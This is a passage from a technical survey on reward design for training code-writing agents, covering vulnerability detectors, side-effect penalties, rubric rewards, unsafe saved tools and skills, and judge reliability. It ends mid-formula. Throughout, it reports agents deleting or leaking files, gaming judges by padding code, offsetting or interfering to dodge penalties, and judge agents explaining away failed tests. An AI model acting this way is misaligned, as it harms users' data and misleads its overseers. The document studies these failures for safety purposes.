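SecCoderX, the method in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026), builds its training tasks from code with known vulnerabilities. For each piece of code, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro guesses what kinds of project it might belong to, then writes programming tasks that are likely to produce the same weakness. This gave 24,000 tasks in five programming languages.

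Each task has a category label from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Script D's flaw, for example, is CWE-78, operating-system command injection. The 24,000 tasks cover 24 categories.

Wu and colleagues also replaced the static analyser with a trained detector. They argue that static analysers cover too few categories and languages, are too slow to check thousands of attempts per training step, and often need a complete program that compiles. Their detector is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained first on examples of GPT-4.1's reasoning about vulnerable code and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. During SecCoderX training, the detector receives the attempt and the task's CWE category, and decides whether the code has that weakness.

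Across four benchmarks, the detector had an average precision of 59.4% and an average recall of 81.2%, so about four in ten of its warnings were false alarms and it missed about one in five vulnerable pieces of code. GPT-4.1 had almost the same precision (59.2%) but lower recall (75.9%). When the category was not named, the detector's precision fell to 54.0% and its recall to 78.8%.

These error rates weaken the reward considerably. If half the code in the benchmarks is vulnerable, a precision of 59.4% and a recall of 81.2% imply a false-alarm rate of

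0.812 × (1 − 0.594) / 0.594 ≈ 0.56

The detector then accepts only 44% of secure code, along with 19% of vulnerable code. The training signal is therefore about a quarter as strong as it would be with a perfect detector. As the policy improves and vulnerable code becomes rarer, a growing share of the warnings will be false. With the same error rates and only 20% of the code vulnerable, precision would fall to about 27%.

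Like faulty tests, the detector probably makes systematic mistakes, so training will favour flaws written in ways it always misses. It also checks only for the category of flaw named in the task. If that category is command injection, code that stores a password in plain text can still pass.

### Keeping empty code from winning

An empty program has no vulnerabilities, so a reward for security alone would favour it. Tests would prevent this, but Wu and colleagues considered it too expensive to write good tests for so many tasks. Instead, they compare each attempt with a reference, which is the original model's own answer before training. The reward is

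r = r_format + r_vul + r_len + r_vul · r_len · (1 + r_ast)

- r_format is 1 if the answer puts its code in a code block.
- r_vul is 2 if the detector finds no weakness and 0 if it finds one.
- r_len is 1 if the code is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the reference. It is −0.5 if the code is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 outside those ranges.
- r_ast is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how similar the two programs' syntax trees are. A syntax tree represents a program's structure, such as which statements are inside which loop, and the comparison ignores the names of variables.

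The table shows some possible rewards for correctly formatted answers.

| Attempt | Detector's verdict | r_len | r_ast | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same length as the reference | secure | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Same length as the reference | vulnerable | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 40% shorter | secure | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Empty | secure | −2 | 0 | −3 |

The product in the formula turns the credit for security into a penalty when the length is wrong, so the empty program scores less than a complete but vulnerable one. The product also increases the effect of each verdict on the score. In the first two rows, a single false alarm lowers a secure program's score by 5.6 points.

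The length limits suit long programs better than small tools. `count_one_bits` has two lines, so a two-line check for negative numbers would double its length and reduce r_len from 1 to −2. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the code works. If the original model's answer was wrong, code that stays close to it keeps the mistake.

Wu and colleagues measured the result with an effective safety rate, in which only secure code earns credit, and earns less if it doesn't fully work. The table shows percentages for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over two security benchmarks. ProSec and SafeCoder are earlier methods that don't use online reinforcement learning.

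| Version | Secure | Working | Effective safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.57 | 57.25 | 32.45 |
| ProSec | 48.30 | 37.15 | 20.53 |
| SafeCoder | 43.71 | 40.35 | 20.15 |
| SecCoderX | 54.03 | 56.31 | 35.82 |

The paper reports a relative gain of about 10% over the original model, which is 3.4 percentage points in absolute terms. Most of the gain comes from the benchmark where a language model judges whether the code works (32.0% to 37.3%). On the benchmark with real unit tests, the gain was 1.4 points, and an older model, CodeLlama-7B, got slightly worse. SecCoderX's clearer achievement is avoiding the large loss of working code that the earlier methods caused.

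Removing the detector's verdict from the reward lowered the share of secure code by 6.0 points, and removing the length term lowered it by 5.7. Removing the syntax-tree term, which rewards similarity to the reference, raised the share of secure code by 2.0 points and the effective safety rate by 0.5, but lowered the score for working code by 5.6. Rewarding similarity therefore helps keep the code working, but it may also stop the model from finding more secure designs.

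### Recording what a script does

None of this would catch script C, because deleting a file is not a weakness that an attacker exploits. Deletion is also one of the most common ways agents do damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Agents overwrote or otherwise wrongly changed files in 44% of them, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on. One agent, asked to install a server, corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, along with the access tokens it contained.

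A verifier can look for such harm by running the script in a sandbox that holds realistic files. The sandbox records every file the script creates, changes or deletes, every network address it contacts and every permission it uses. The verifier then subtracts a penalty for each effect that the task didn't call for:

R = R_task − Σ w_e

Here the sum covers the unexpected effects, and w_e is the penalty for effect e. A forgotten temporary file might cost 0.05, and the loss of a user's file might cost 1. For a folder with two old logs, the record could look like this:

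| Script | Recorded effects | Unexpected effects |
|---|---|---|
| A | Moves two files to the archive | None |
| C | Deletes two files | Two deletions |
| A with a hidden upload | Moves two files, contacts an outside address | One network contact |
| D with an ordinary folder name | Starts a shell, moves two files | None, unless the task forbids shells |

When the raw record shows a deletion, the verifier has to check whether the file's contents still exist somewhere. Even script A deletes files if the archive is on another disk, because the computer moves a file between disks by copying it and then deleting the original. The record also covers only the test runs, so the verifier would miss a script that deletes files only on the first day of each month.

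The designer also has to list the expected effects. This is easy for the log tool, but much harder for a request like "tidy up this server", where the expected effects depend on wishes the user never stated.

### Penalising side effects without a list

An older line of research tries to penalise side effects without listing them, mostly using simulated agents in small grid worlds. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers studying language-model agents have mostly looked at such effects when evaluating agents, not when training them.

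Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty based on which situations an agent can still reach. The verifier compares the actual state of the world, s, with a baseline state, s′, and calculates

d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over all of them. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from state s to state x, and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. The designer multiplies the penalty by a chosen factor and subtracts the result from the task reward.

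Suppose the world consists of two old logs, each of which can be in the folder, in the archive or gone. The agent can reach all nine possible states from the start. Script A moves both logs, but the agent could move them back, so all nine states remain reachable and the penalty is 0. Script C deletes both logs, which leaves one reachable state and a penalty of 8/9. A script that deletes just one log leaves three reachable states and a penalty of 6/9. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can restore the baseline, would penalise the loss of one log as much as the loss of both.

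The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the state before the agent started, which is the obvious choice, the agent is penalized even for changes it didn't cause. If another program deletes an expired file while the agent is working, the agent can avoid the penalty by blocking that program. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In their example, an agent takes a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it.

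Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This removes the reason to interfere but creates a new problem, called offsetting. Suppose a nightly job deletes old logs, and the user asks the agent to rescue them. The agent earns its reward for rescuing the logs, then deletes them to reduce its penalty, since they would be gone if it had never acted. An agent that earns its reward only if the logs still exist at the end has less reason to do this.

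Krakovna and colleagues compare the current state with the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each change then counts once, when the agent makes it, so undoing it later brings no benefit. But an action can also have delayed effects, as when a script schedules a deletion for tomorrow and leaves every file in place today. They therefore simulate the future from both states, with the agent doing nothing further, and compare the results.

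A related method, attainable utility preservation, compares goals instead of states. It penalises the agent for the average change in how well it could achieve a set of other goals. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) is motivated by the possibility that the designer's reward may be wrong. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many other goals will often also keep the ability to pursue the right one. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the method produced cautious and effective behaviour even when the other goals were random.

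This penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), counting both helps to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular abilities. The penalty could apply to a script that gave itself administrator rights, because those rights would make many new goals achievable. Relative reachability ignores gains, so it would not penalize the script for them.

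Neither penalty is easy to calculate for a real computer. With 10,000 logs, the small example above would have 3^10,000 states. A verifier could approximate such a penalty by running a fixed set of unrelated jobs after each script, such as restoring a backup or compiling a project, and checking that they still work. If the penalty is too high, the highest-scoring script is one that does nothing, even when the user wants files deleted.

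### Scoring the whole rollout

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained language-model agents directly on safety, using a rubric for each task. The rubric covers the whole rollout under four headings: tool-use safety (which tools the agent calls and in what order), argument safety (what it passes to them), response safety (the final answer) and helpfulness (whether the agent did a legitimate task).

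GPT-5.1 writes the rubric as a list of yes-or-no criteria, for example that the agent must not call a certain tool or that an amount must stay below 1,000. Ordinary code checks all the criteria except one, the question of whether the agent refused, which goes to a judge model. If a share p of the (weighted) criteria under a heading hold, that heading scores 2p − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. The reward for a completed rollout is a weighted average of the headings, minus 0.6 if the final response has an empty reasoning trace. The weights depend on the type of task:

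| Heading | Weight in harmful tasks | Weight in sensitive tasks | Weight in benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Arguments | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Response | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

An average can hide a serious mistake. Suppose that, in a sensitive task, the agent calls the right deletion tool and reports back properly, but gives it the wrong folder. If arguments score −1 and the other headings score 1, the reward is

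(2.5 − 2.0 + 1.5 + 2.5) / 8.5 ≈ 0.53

RUBAS can mark a criterion as strict, but breaking it lowers only the score for that heading.

Even so, the training substantially reduced unsafe behaviour. Loye and colleagues averaged the failure rates on four safety benchmarks. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% for a simpler rule-based reward. The advantage over the simpler reward was much smaller for the 14-billion-parameter version (24.8% against 26.4%). For a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the average fell only from 37.1% to 28.2%. The training also lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the BFCL tool-calling benchmark from 83.7% to 79.5%.

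Some of the lowest failure rates came from models that had stopped working. After training on fixed pairs of good and bad rollouts, the 14-billion-parameter model had an average failure rate of 11.8% because it did almost nothing. Its tool-calling score was 0.2%.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to clear unnecessary files and apps from a full phone. Several of the comparison models deleted a camera app and a banking app. The RUBAS model responded with a question about which apps to remove, which Loye and colleagues interpret as recognising the risk of losing data. But the model's printed reasoning doesn't mention that risk. It includes the incorrect claim that no function can show the size of the apps, when the search function, which the model never tried, does show it. The result was safer, but the example is weak evidence that the model had learned caution.

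RUBAS would need some adapting for self-written tools, because its criteria name tools and arguments the designer knows in advance. An agent that writes scripts may make only one kind of call, "run this code", whether the code archives logs or deletes them. The rubric would have to refer to the code's recorded effects instead, with criteria such as "no file outside these two folders changes".

### When agents save and reuse unsafe tools

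An unsafe tool that an agent stores can do harm in every later task, while a script it discards can do harm only once. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 25 pairs of tasks, each built around a different type of vulnerability. In one pair, the agent writes a tool to unpack an archive, then has to unpack another archive that might contain a file with a path such as `../etc/passwd`. A careless tool would write that file outside the intended folder.

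Across eight models, the second task was unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The stored tool itself was vulnerable in 34.5% of cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a check. Scanning each new tool before storing it could therefore prevent only about half of these failures.

In another example, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer data. The tool worked from a fixed list of details to remove, including names and phone numbers. The agent later used it on medical records, where age and postal code can also identify a patient, and the tool left both in.

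These rates don't measure how often stored tools are unsafe in normal use, because Shao and colleagues designed every case to expose a vulnerability. Each model had only 25 cases, so a single case changes its rate by 4 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and the model with the best result. Even tools written for protection can be flawed. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), agents write tools that check for risky actions, and a language-model judge found vulnerabilities in over 20% of the first versions by DeepSeek and GPT-4o.

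Shao and colleagues proposed scanning new tools and having a judge recheck them at each reuse, but did not test this. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, later tested a similar idea on skills, which are saved procedures that an agent follows in later tasks. In one example, a user asks for a Git hook (a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves work to a project) that sends local settings files to a team address, and the agent saves the procedure as the standard one. Much later, the agent is asked only for the standard hooks, and it installs one that sends out the secret settings.

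One benchmark has 525 tasks in 25 sequences. Each sequence alternates between malicious tasks and related harmless ones, then ends with three harmless tasks in a new session where only the saved skills remain. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 of these combinations caused harm in the new session. Learning also made the agents better at harmless tasks in 15 combinations, so a reward for usefulness alone could favour a method that also carries harm into later sessions.

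The remedy, SafeEvolve, has a critic mark the unsafe passages when the agent saves a skill. Another component may then delete or narrow those passages but can't add anything. When the agent looks for a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk, and it retires skills that have repeatedly been involved in harm. In the new session, the share of tasks involving harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. Half the earlier tasks were malicious, a much larger share than most agents would meet, and all the agents used the same underlying model.

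SafeEvolve filters a library of skills but doesn't train the model that writes them. Rewards that do train the model can make the problem worse. For example, unsafe functions would earn SAGE's extra point for reuse just as safe ones would. Competition for space can also remove good tools, and the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that selection can eliminate safety tools. It also warns that individually safe tools can be dangerous together. A tool that reads settings files and one that posts text to a website may each pass every check but leak a password when used together.

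### Permissions instead of rewards

A reward only makes unsafe scripts less likely. If a trained agent still writes a destructive script once in 1,000 tasks, a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day can expect about ten of them daily. Many engineers would limit what any script can do, however the agent was trained. Shao and colleagues recommend running all agent-written code in a sandbox with hard limits on files, network, memory and processor time, and requiring human approval for high-stakes operations. Loye and colleagues also advise combining their training method with monitoring and human confirmation.

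The sandbox could give the log tool access to only the two folders and no network access. The attack on script D would then fail to delete `/srv/backup`, and a hidden upload would also fail, regardless of what the policy has learned.

But on Unix systems, moving a file out of a folder requires the same permission as deleting it, so a sandbox that relies on ordinary permissions can't let script A work without also letting script C destroy the logs. The attack on D could still delete everything in the two folders.

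Permissions are also hard to set for broader tasks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that agents often have good reasons to use files outside the project, since programs read the user's settings and package managers write to shared folders. Permissions narrow enough to prevent damage therefore also stop useful work. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a similar limit for gates that block an agent's actions based on a record of the task. These gates help when failures are frequent and the record is enough to identify them, but they can hurt when an action calls for judgement, and they block correct actions when the record is wrong.

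An agent can cause harm using only permitted actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites an experiment in which leading agents repeated a write in 56% to 74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. If the write is a payment, the user may pay twice. Request keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request, reduced such repeats from 28% to 4%. A self-written tool could use these keys, and its schema could specify whether a call is safe to retry.

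Another option is to undo the damage. *Planarian* (2026) describes saving the state of an agent's environment so that the agent can return to it after a mistake, and argues that this has to cover remote services as well as local files. This would restore the logs that script C deleted, provided somebody noticed in time, but a stranger who had received an uploaded password would still have it.

The approaches therefore leave different gaps:

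| Approach | Weakness in D | Deletion by C | Hidden upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | Finds it if a rule covers it | Can't tell whether the user wanted it | Finds it only if a rule covers it |
| Trained detector | Finds most cases, with many false alarms | Not designed for it | Finds it only if training covered it |
| Penalty for recorded effects | Misses it unless a test attacks the script | Catches it | Catches it if it happens during a test |
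| Permissions | Limit the damage | Don't prevent it | Prevent it if they block the network |
| Undoing changes | Restores files if somebody notices | Restores files if somebody notices | Can't undo it |

Sandbox permissions can also hide bad behaviour from the reward. If the sandbox blocks an upload during training and the script carries on, the logs still reach the archive and the tests pass. The script gets full reward, and training reinforces the attempted upload. When someone later runs the agent with network access, the upload succeeds. A verifier can avoid this by recording blocked attempts and penalising them as if they had succeeded.

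## Intent: whether the script does what the person meant

A script can pass every test, run quickly and leave no unexpected effects, and still not do what the user wanted. The actual request uses the word "archive", which rules out deletion. If the user had asked the agent to "clear out the old logs" instead, deletion would be one possible reading and script C would be defensible. But a user who writes "clear out" may also want to keep the files and not think to mention it.

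### What the request leaves out

People leave out what seems obvious to them. The request for the log tool doesn't define a log file, and the tests described so far assume that log file names end in `.log`. The user may also have compressed logs with names like `web.log.gz`, which script A ignores. A running program may also have a log it hasn't written to for a month. Script A moves that file, and the program may then keep writing to it in the archive.

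The right answer also depends on circumstances the request doesn't mention. If the user is tidying up because the disk is full, moving the logs to an archive on the same disk frees no space.

The Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that people often can't state all their expectations until a counterexample shows them what they left out. In the team's records of engineers working with a coding assistant, one user asks why the assistant overwrote an existing document, and another asks why it ignored a method the user had written for the task. Few people would think to mention either point in a request, and a test suite covers only what its author thought of. The team therefore tried three other sources of reward: a judge with a rubric, a judge that operates the finished program, and the reactions of users.

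### Scoring against a rubric

The rubric judge scores web pages, where tests can't determine whether the result looks right. The Qwen Team used 671 tasks and eight models. Each task has a checklist of 25.9 criteria on average. Of these criteria, 37.7% concern function, 19.0% concern content, and the rest cover appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. The judge model takes the source code and screenshots as input and scores the page from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A checklist for the log tool could include "no log is lost" and "a caller who mistypes the folder name gets an error".

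The judges ranked the eight models in nearly the same order as people did. Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.714 for one judge model and 0.786 for the other. Eight models form 28 pairs, so the first judge ordered 24 of them as people did and the second ordered 25. But when comparing two pages for the same task, the judges agreed with people only 34.2% to 41.4% of the time. The judge whose ranking of models was closer to people's agreed with them less often on these single comparisons.

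These percentages are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define agreement or explain how it treats ties. If people and judges always picked a winner, random guessing would give 50% agreement. Agreement of 34% would then mean that the judge usually preferred the page people liked less, and its ranking of the models would probably be reversed. It is more likely that many of the mismatches are cases where only the people or only the judge called a tie. The paper also counts only 15,698 of the 18,788 comparisons possible with 671 tasks and 28 pairs of models.

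Even between people, agreement can depend heavily on whether ties count. In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), two experts compared 100 pairs of web pages. They agreed on 65.0% of the pairs when ties counted and on 91.3% when they didn't. With a rubric, on a set of 50 pairs, agreement rose to 92.0% even with ties counted.

A rubric can make raters agree with each other without bringing them closer to what the user wanted. The pages in Li and colleagues' benchmark came from a public site where the people who made the requests had also picked the better page. Experts working without a rubric matched those choices in only 53.0% of cases when ties were included and 77.4% when they were excluded. Li and colleagues treat the original choices as subjective and replace them with expert labels. That makes sense for a benchmark of quality, but the person who made the request is the better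 authority on what it meant.

### Ranking models and ranking attempts

A judge can be unreliable on individual pairs of pages and still rank models well, because its errors average out over many comparisons. The Qwen comparison has about 560 tasks for each pair of models. If a judge picked the better page 60% of the time, with independent errors, most of its 560 verdicts would favour the better model more than 99.99% of the time. Averaging doesn't help a reward in this way, because a reward has to score one attempt at one task.

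Suppose a group contains two attempts and the judge gives the better one the higher score with probability a. GRPO turns any difference between two scores into advantages of +1 and −1, so the average advantage of the better attempt is

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

In *WebDevJudge*, the best model that scored pages one at a time agreed with the experts on 63.9% of 654 pairs. At that rate, the average advantage would be only 0.28, compared with 1 for a perfect judge. Models did better when they saw both pages together (70.3% at best), but people reached 84.6%.

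Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that disagreement on single pairs makes judges look worse than they are. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which each item has a strength θ and item i beats item j with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

When two items are nearly equal, the choice between them is close to random, and a wrong verdict hardly affects the overall ranking. In tests on school texts, one small model kept its verdict in only 22% of pairs when the two texts swapped places, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two models' rankings matched the human ranking about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69).

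This is more useful for ranking models or essays than for reinforcement learning. The attempts in a GRPO group come from one policy working on one prompt, so many are close in quality. In those cases, judges are least reliable and GRPO magnifies small differences in score. A judge is more useful when the group also contains obvious failures.

A good ranking is also weak evidence about what kind of errors a judge makes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares five judges with human votes on nine systems. The median τ was 0.667, while the median agreement on single verdicts was 0.217 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For every judge, random errors could have produced the observed τ, so the ranking alone could not show whether the errors were systematic. This matters for a reward because systematic errors do more harm in training than random ones, as with faulty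 tests.

The Qwen Team also measured how well a judge orders attempts at the same task, which is closer to what a reward has to do. The judge was an agent that inspected whole software projects, and the team compared its scores with the results of each project's original tests. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent, τ was 0.579, which means it ordered about 79% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. The projects came from several models, and the team selected ones with widely different test results, so a GRPO group would probably be harder to order.

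Early versions of this judge often read the code without running it. Some fixed the project's bugs before grading it or explained away failed tests. Better instructions raised τ from 0.379 to 0.473 for one model, but a final version with long lists of prohibited commands did slightly worse on most measures. A more detailed rubric can therefore make a judge less accurate.

### Operating the finished program

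A judge that only reads code and looks at screenshots can't tell whether a button works. The interactive judge in *The Verification Horizon* tests a web page in three steps:

1. A model reads the request and a description of the page, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records what happens.
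3. A judge model scores the recording and the source code against the rubric.

In reinforcement learning, policies trained with static judges wrote longer and longer style and script code, which raised their scores without making the pages better. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher, probably because unused code doesn't change what happens in the browser, so padding brings little reward. Padding could still raise the score, however, because the judge still receives the source code and some padding, such as needless animations, shows up on screen.

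The team also used the judge to choose training examples, keeping the best of four attempts at each task. Fine-tuning on these examples raised a Qwen model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84. The team did not compare this with fine-tuning on randomly chosen attempts, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. The model's score on an automated benchmark rose by 36 points, but repeated runs of the same model differed by up to 30 points.

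Li and colleagues found no advantage in a judge that operates the page. Their agent agreed with the experts on 60.6% of pairs, slightly less often than the best model that saw only the code and a screenshot. The agent made mistakes in planning and using the page, and sometimes reported that a feature didn't work when the agent itself had failed to operate it. The Qwen Team writes all the actions in advance partly to avoid such accumulating errors, although a fixed list can't adapt if a page does something unexpected. The two findings are compatible, because a judge can be no more accurate than another on ordinary pages and still be harder to exploit.

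For a command-line tool, running the script and inspecting the folders is already an interactive check. A judge could add criteria that are hard to write as tests, such as whether the caller can work out from an error message what to do next.

### Learning from users' reactions

Users know better than any judge what they meant, and they often reveal it in their next message. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 conversations between its senior engineers and a coding assistant. A language model labelled each user message as positive, negative or neutral towards the assistant's previous work. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied users tend to move on to the next task without comment.

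The negative messages had several causes:

| Cause | Share of negative messages | Example of a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty work | 56.6% | A height limit still has no effect |
| Misunderstanding | 21.1% | The user meant the button in the popup, not the one in the list |
| Omission | 8.9% | The assistant ignored the time window |
| Doing too much | 6.3% | The assistant changed colours that the user wanted to keep |
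| Inefficiency | 4.9% | The installation has run for half an hour |
| Poor communication | 2.1% | The report isn't clear enough |

Misunderstandings, omissions and doing too much are failures of intent, and together they account for 36.3% of the complaints.

The team compared three ways of training on these conversations. Plain imitation trains the model to reproduce everything the assistant wrote. Weighted imitation gives text a weight of 1.2 if the user approved of it, 1.0 if the reaction was neutral and 0.8 if the user rejected it. The model still learns to imitate rejected work, but less strongly.

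The third method, Span-KTO, pushes the model away from rejected work. For each stretch of text S that answers one user message, it calculates

r(S) = Σ log(π / π_ref)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to a token, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and the sum covers all tokens in the stretch. Let a be r(S) minus a running average of such values, and let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). Training then minimises

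−σ(β · a) if the user approved, or −σ(−β · a) if the user objected

This makes approved text more likely and rejected text less likely. Because σ flattens at both ends, the training signal fades once the model has moved far enough. The constant β controls how quickly it fades. On neutral stretches of text, the model learns by ordinary imitation.

Span-KTO solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation and about 55% for weighted imitation. On the company's own software benchmark, it scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for plain imitation. It scored highest on all five benchmarks, though weighted imitation came within 0.4 points on one of them. These comparisons use the best checkpoint of each method.

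In weighted imitation, discarding rejected text altogether by giving it a weight of 0 lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. Much of the code in a rejected answer is probably fine, even if one part of it annoyed the user.

The benchmarks mostly show that the model solved more coding tasks, and they don't measure whether it understood unstated wishes any better. When a language model rated the agent's behaviour on tasks the agent failed to solve, the largest improvements were in efficiency and communication.

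Other researchers had less success with user reactions. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports mixed results from training on negative reactions in two public collections of conversations, partly because poor prompts often lead to poor feedback. Senior engineers at one company probably give clearer reasons for their complaints than the general public does.

Users' reactions can also be wrong. A user who sees an empty log folder might thank the agent for script C and discover the loss months later. In its labelling instructions, the Qwen Team allows for this by asking for separate records of what the user expressed and whether it was fair, and warns against using praise for faulty code as a good example. But the labelling model has to detect the fault. The most informative complaint about a stored tool may come long after the conversation in which the agent wrote the tool.

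### Settling intent before writing the code

An agent can avoid some of these problems by asking the user what they want before it writes the script. According to *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), leading code models wrote code without asking for clarification in over 63% of ambiguous cases. When models did ask, the share of problems they solved on the first try rose by an average of 45.97 percentage points within five exchanges.

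A system called ClarifyGPT tests whether a request is ambiguous by writing several solutions and checking whether they behave alike. For "clear out the old logs", some solutions would delete the files and others would move them, which is a good reason to ask the person what they meant. The test misses the ambiguity if every solution makes the same wrong assumption.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to ask better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) removes details from real software issues and trains an 8-billion-parameter model to ask for the missing details. After fine-tuning on 3,000 examples, the model often asked stock questions or asked about details already in the description. The next stage used GRPO with a rubric that rewarded questions without these faults.

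A reward for the whole task needs to include a penalty for each question, or the agent will ask too many. Suppose a correct script earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and each question subtracts c. If the two readings of "clear out" are equally likely, guessing earns 0.5 on average and asking earns 1 − c, so asking is better whenever c is below 0.5. If one reading is 98% likely, asking is better only when c is below 0.02. A wrong guess that destroys files should earn less than one that does nothing. If it earns −1, that limit doubles to 0.04.

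Instead of asking an open question, the agent can show examples and let the user accept or reject them. TiCoder, which *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they give different results. It shows the user a possible result, and the user answers yes, no or undefined. The system then discards programs that conflict with the answers. For the log tool, the exchange could go like this:

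| Example shown to the user | Answer | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| An old `web.log` no longer exists anywhere | No | The tool must not delete logs |
| An old `web.log` is now in the archive | Yes | The tool moves them |
| An old `web.log.gz` is still in the folder | No | Compressed logs count as logs |

Each answer can become a test, so the user's intent directly shapes the reward. In a small controlled study from 2024, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and they reported less mental effort. For larger experiments, *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) replaced the user with a reference program that always answered correctly, but real users sometimes make mistakes.

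A formal specification can settle the question for every input at once. Of the two conditions in the log tool's specification, "clear out the old logs" gives only the first, which says that the old logs leave the folder and everything else stays:

F′ = F \ M

Script C satisfies the first equation. The word "archive" adds a second, A′ = A ∪ M, which requires the old logs to be in the archive, and script C violates it. A user who reads only the first equation may not notice that the second is missing. Concrete examples are easier to check than equations, but they don't specify what the script should do in other cases.

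### Whether a fixed reward can last

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy improves, so developers must keep changing the verifier. Its experiments don't test this directly. The padding result shows that one kind of judge was harder to exploit than another, but the interactive judge did not later fail in any run. The team updated its monitor for cheating during training but compared that run only with one that had no monitor, so a fixed monitor might have done as well. The diagram of policy and verifier overtaking each other in turn is a sketch and doesn't plot measurements.

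The case therefore rests mainly on theory. A proxy differs from the user's intent somewhere, and a stronger policy is more likely to find the difference because it searches more widely. This is plausible, and script C shows how it could happen. A weak policy might never find deletion as a way to satisfy F′ = F \ M, while a stronger one could find that deleting is quicker than moving. But the argument doesn't establish how soon a policy will find such a gap, or that it will find every one. Rice's theorem also doesn't imply that a particular checker gets worse over time.

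An exact verifier is an exception to this claim, which holds better for judges and incomplete tests. Suppose the task is to count the ones in numbers from 0 to 65,535. The verifier can try all 65,536 inputs, so no wrong function can pass, however capable the policy is, provided the function always gives the same output for the same input and can't interfere with the check. A proof checker with a complete specification has the same advantage. The policy can still stop learning from such a reward once all its attempts succeed, but the remedy is harder tasks, not a different verifier.

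Research on rubrics gives further reasons to update them. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues that a fixed rubric may be so strict early in training that every attempt scores low, leaving the policy nothing to learn from, and that the policy may later find superficial ways to satisfy it. *DR Tulu* (2025), which concerns research reports, points out that a fixed rubric can't account for evidence the policy finds during training.

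A verifier that changes can also get worse. In *EvoLM* (2026), a model learns to write rubrics while the policy trains. Over 85% of its rubrics were valid at the start. Without a reward for correct format, that share fell to 23% by step 1,000, but with the reward it stayed at 99%. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that a rubric updated during training responds only to tricks the policy has already used. Its method simulates such tricks and repairs the rubric before training starts.

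A developer can also measure whether a reward is becoming less useful before replacing it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a test in which, every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both score the policy's answers to unfamiliar prompts. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's scores level off or fall, the policy is probably learning to score well with the training judge rather than to answer better. Only a growing gap counts as a warning, so the judges' scores can differ by a constant amount. The method can't detect a mistake that both judges share, such as assuming that "clear out" means delete.

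## Combining the signals into one reward

A verifier can score one script for correctness, robustness, speed, safety and intent, but training needs a single advantage for each attempt. The designer therefore has to decide how much a high score on one quality can offset a low score on another, and a poor choice can give a useless script the highest reward in its group.

### Adding the scores

The simplest method is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. *SecureCodeRL* uses

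R = 0.6 · F + 0.4 · S

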